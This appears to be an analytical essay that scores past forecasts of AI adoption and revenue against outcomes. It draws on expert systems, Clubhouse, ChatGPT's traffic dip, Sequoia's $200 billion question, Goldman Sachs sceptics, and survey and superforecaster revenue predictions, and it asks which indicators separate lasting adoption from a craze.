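No single forecast captures what people expected during that boom, but companies that built these systems presumably expected to keep using them. Taking 1987 as his starting point, the researcher Grandon Gill found that only about a third of the first wave of commercial systems were still thriving in 1992. Many of the others declined because users hadn't taken to them, their developers had left or the firm's priorities had changed. Most had not failed technically or economically. Coding agents depend less on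 a customer's own specialists, because the supplier delivers each new model, but the case still shows that a tool can save money and fall out of use within five years.

Clubhouse, an app for live audio conversations, faded much faster. Its monthly installs fell from about 9.6 million in February 2021, during the pandemic, to fewer than a million in April. Investors reportedly valued the company at $4 billion that April. Two years later it cut more than half of its staff.

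ChatGPT also seemed to be losing popularity in the summer of 2023. Visits to its website fell by almost 10 percent in June, the first monthly drop since its launch, and fell again in July and August. News reports suggested that the novelty was wearing off. But OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024, twice as many as in November 2023. School holidays probably explain much of the dip, since visits recovered in the autumn.

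By August 2023, ChatGPT's visits were about a fifth below their May level, whereas Clubhouse's monthly installs once fell by 90 percent in two months. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because installs count only new users, while visits also include returning ones. The fall in installs therefore couldn't prove on its own that Clubhouse's existing users had left. Three bad months, such as Anthropic's slow summer of 2026, are weak evidence for or against product-market fit.

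### Does disappointment lead to success?

Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, has published its "hype cycle" since 1995. On this chart, a technology climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a trough of disillusionment, and then recovers as people learn what it is good for.

Gartner's old charts don't support the hype cycle well. Michael Mullany, a venture investor, reviewed the charts from 2000 to 2016 and found more than 200 technologies, about 50 of which appeared in only one year. Only a handful moved through the stages in the expected order. In 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. These estimates depend heavily on judgements about what counts as a trough. If they are roughly right, a slump in enthusiasm is a mildly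 bad sign, and plenty of successful technologies never have one.

The chart also measures opinion more than use. Gartner moved generative AI into the "trough of disillusionment" in 2025, when the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies grew almost fivefold.

### Cahn's $200 billion question

In September 2023, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia asked where the revenue would come from to pay for AI chips. Nvidia, the main supplier, was selling about $50 billion of them a year. Cahn doubled that because chips are about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies using the computing could earn a 50 percent margin. He concluded that each year's chips would have to generate $200 billion in revenue.

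David Cahn's $200 billion figure was a requirement, not a forecast. *Lessons from David Cahn* quotes his definition of it as the lifetime revenue needed to cover each year of spending on chips. Comparing it with one year's sales therefore overstates the gap.

Nine months later, Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* repeated the calculation with Nvidia's higher sales. Cahn estimated that $500 billion of the $600 billion had no visible source, even after generously assuming that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta would each earn $10 billion a year in new AI revenue. He also expected Nvidia's next chip to bring "a final surge in demand", after which buyers would have stockpiled enough, a prediction that can be scored under the rule.

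By July 2026, Cahn had updated his estimate, putting the year's spending on AI infrastructure at $1.5 trillion and the revenue required at $3 trillion, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI loses top exec Fidji Simo*.

The gap Cahn worried about is now much larger in dollars but smaller relative to AI companies' revenue. In June 2024, the required revenue was about 175 times OpenAI's annual revenue of $3.4 billion, and OpenAI had most of the market. By July 2026, it was about 30 times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. From the start of 2025 to September 2026, the two companies took in about $73 billion, well short of the $200 billion that Cahn thought one year of chip purchases at 2023 levels had to earn. The $73 billion excludes what Google, Meta and others earn from AI.

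Cahn, whom sceptics often cite, never doubted that people would use AI. He expected investors to lose money and founders to benefit from cheap computing, much as happened with the internet. In Sequoia's *AI in 2026*, written in late 2025, he predicted that data centres and human-level AI would be delayed but that adoption would not. A year later, adoption has kept rising.

### Goldman's sceptic marks his own work

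In *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs report, Nathan and Grimberg (2024) gave the most attention to two prominent sceptics. One was Jim Covello, the investment bank's head of global equity research, who asked what problem AI would solve that was worth the trillion dollars companies were about to spend on it. Eighteen months after ChatGPT's launch, he said, "not one truly transformative—let alone cost-effective—application has been found". His team had found that AI could update the team's company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

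Covello guessed that investors might lose enthusiasm if important uses didn't become more apparent within 12 to 18 months, or by December 2025 at the latest. Investors stayed enthusiastic, but that doesn't prove him wrong, because an important use may have appeared in time. His colleague George Lee, an optimist, dates the product-market fit of coding agents to the end of 2025. The prediction gets no score here because a warning that enthusiasm may fade unless something happens is very hard to get wrong.

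Covello began Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a June podcast interview, by listing his mistakes. Consumers had taken up AI much faster than he expected. He had predicted that the big cloud companies would cut their spending if their shares lagged for long enough, but they spent more even though their shares lagged. He also said the technology had made "incredible progress".

In 2024 he also doubted that costs would fall much while Nvidia had no serious competitor, but Tunguz estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold a year. Customers' bills have still risen, because agents use so many more tokens.

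Covello was right that chip makers would profit first, and he had not become less sceptical about everyone else. Anthropic's operating profit for April to June, which outsiders didn't yet know about, is some evidence against his view, though its loss in the next quarter partly weakens that evidence. His remaining test is whether the companies that use AI make or save money with it. He thinks there may be a problem if people are still saying "it's early" in two years, though his interviewer pointed out that he had set much the same deadline two years before.

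The other sceptic, the economist Daron Acemoglu, showed how he calculated his forecast. He combined an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of work with another that only 23 percent of that work would be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all work. Studies suggested labour savings of 27 percent on those tasks. Since labour is a little over half of all costs, this implies a productivity gain of at most 0.66 percent over the decade, or about 0.5 percent after allowing for harder tasks. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman, expected a gain of 9 percent.

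It is too early to judge either of them, but Acemoglu's 4.6 percent already looks low. By May 2026, workers were using generative AI in 6.3 percent of American work hours. The comparison is rough, because using AI for an hour doesn't prove it was worth paying for. His doubt about productivity has held up better, since the gains are still hard to find in national statistics.

### The year of agents

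In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed, which seems a little harsh because Altman had hedged it and it was about half right. Coding agents were doing real work at companies such as Shopify by December, but nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity.

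Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a bolder prediction in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. In JetBrains' survey, more than a year later, developers estimated that agents wrote about 42 percent of code. The total rises only to 76 percent when it includes code that developers wrote with AI's help. Amodei may have been thinking of companies like his own, where the share was much higher, but he didn't say so.

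Both men were selling agents, but their errors were about speed, and a customer who had planned for a change in two years instead of one would have planned well. The forecast by O'Laughlin and colleagues of Claude Code's share of commits isn't due until the end of December 2026.

### Forecasts of revenue

People who forecast AI revenue have mostly guessed too low, even when they expected AI to improve quickly. In a survey at the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for the end of that year. Their median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

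Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents were also overconfident, since the ranges they gave an 80 percent chance of containing the answer did so only 58 percent of the time.

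The same people predicted AI's abilities well. They expected models to score 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7 percent. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of fixing real software bugs, forecasting 88 percent against an actual 80.9. Most had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Although they were unusually excited about AI, they still underestimated how much people would pay for it.

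In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored a wider set of forecasts from the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records, mainly in geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of its superforecasters finished in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

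| Forecast of annualised revenue | For | Forecast ($ billion) | Actual ($ billion) | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median, three companies | End of 2025 | 16 | 30.4 | 1.9 |
| *AI 2027*, largest company | September 2026 | 38 | 71 | 1.9 |
| Superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | 90 | About 131 by November | 1.5 |
| Todd, leading AI companies | End of 2026 | 225 | About 131 by November | 0.6 |

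*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes more capable than people, gave a revenue figure that was only about half of what Anthropic reached. Many readers had thought the scenario wildly aggressive. Todd puts the combined total for OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, so the two companies reached the superforecasters' total at least five months early.

Todd's own forecast was about 1.7 times the actual figure, a larger error than that of the superforecasters, whose forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.5. But if OpenAI's partner sales are counted in full, the total is about $151 billion and Todd's forecast is slightly closer than theirs. His forecast may also include companies other than these two. Todd says that revenue is the one forecast on which he may have been too optimistic, and that the outcome is within the range he gave.

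Most of the misses behind Todd's headline concern AI capabilities rather than adoption. He forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them in September 2026. Forecasts of AI use were closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on jobs or economic growth by now.

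The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is fair for mathematics, less true for use and revenue, and wrong for the economy as a whole. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so many forecasts were too low for the same reason, and a dozen such misses may be little more evidence than two or three. If progress had slowed, just as many forecasts would have been too optimistic.

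Todd has a personal interest in this result because it vindicates him. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and people accused him of believing company hype. He also chose which forecasts to include, but he reports his own bad ones, including a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

### What told lasting adoption from a craze

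Four of the older cases have a clear outcome. In each, the figure that got the attention was a poor guide.

| Case | What people were watching | What showed the outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, late 1990s | Capacity at one company | Traffic across all networks | Lasted |
| Expert systems, 1980s | Systems built and money saved | Share still in use five years later | Mostly faded |
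| Clubhouse, 2021 | Installs and the company's valuation | Whether interest survived the pandemic | Faded |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Three months of falling visits | Weekly users a year later | Lasted |

Repeated use across all suppliers, measured at least a year after the excitement, correctly separates the successes from the failures in these cases. Investment doesn't, because both attracted a lot of it, and a short dip or surge doesn't either. Revenue is harder to judge, since ChatGPT earned little in its first months and expert systems seem to have paid for themselves before companies dropped them. For coding agents, the first customers of the November models reached the one-year mark only in the last few weeks.

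An indicator measured after a year comes close to restating the outcome. Patterns are also easy to find in four cases. An indicator unrelated to lasting adoption would still pick out the right two of the four by chance 1 time in 6, and anyone who knows the outcomes can try several indicators until one fits.
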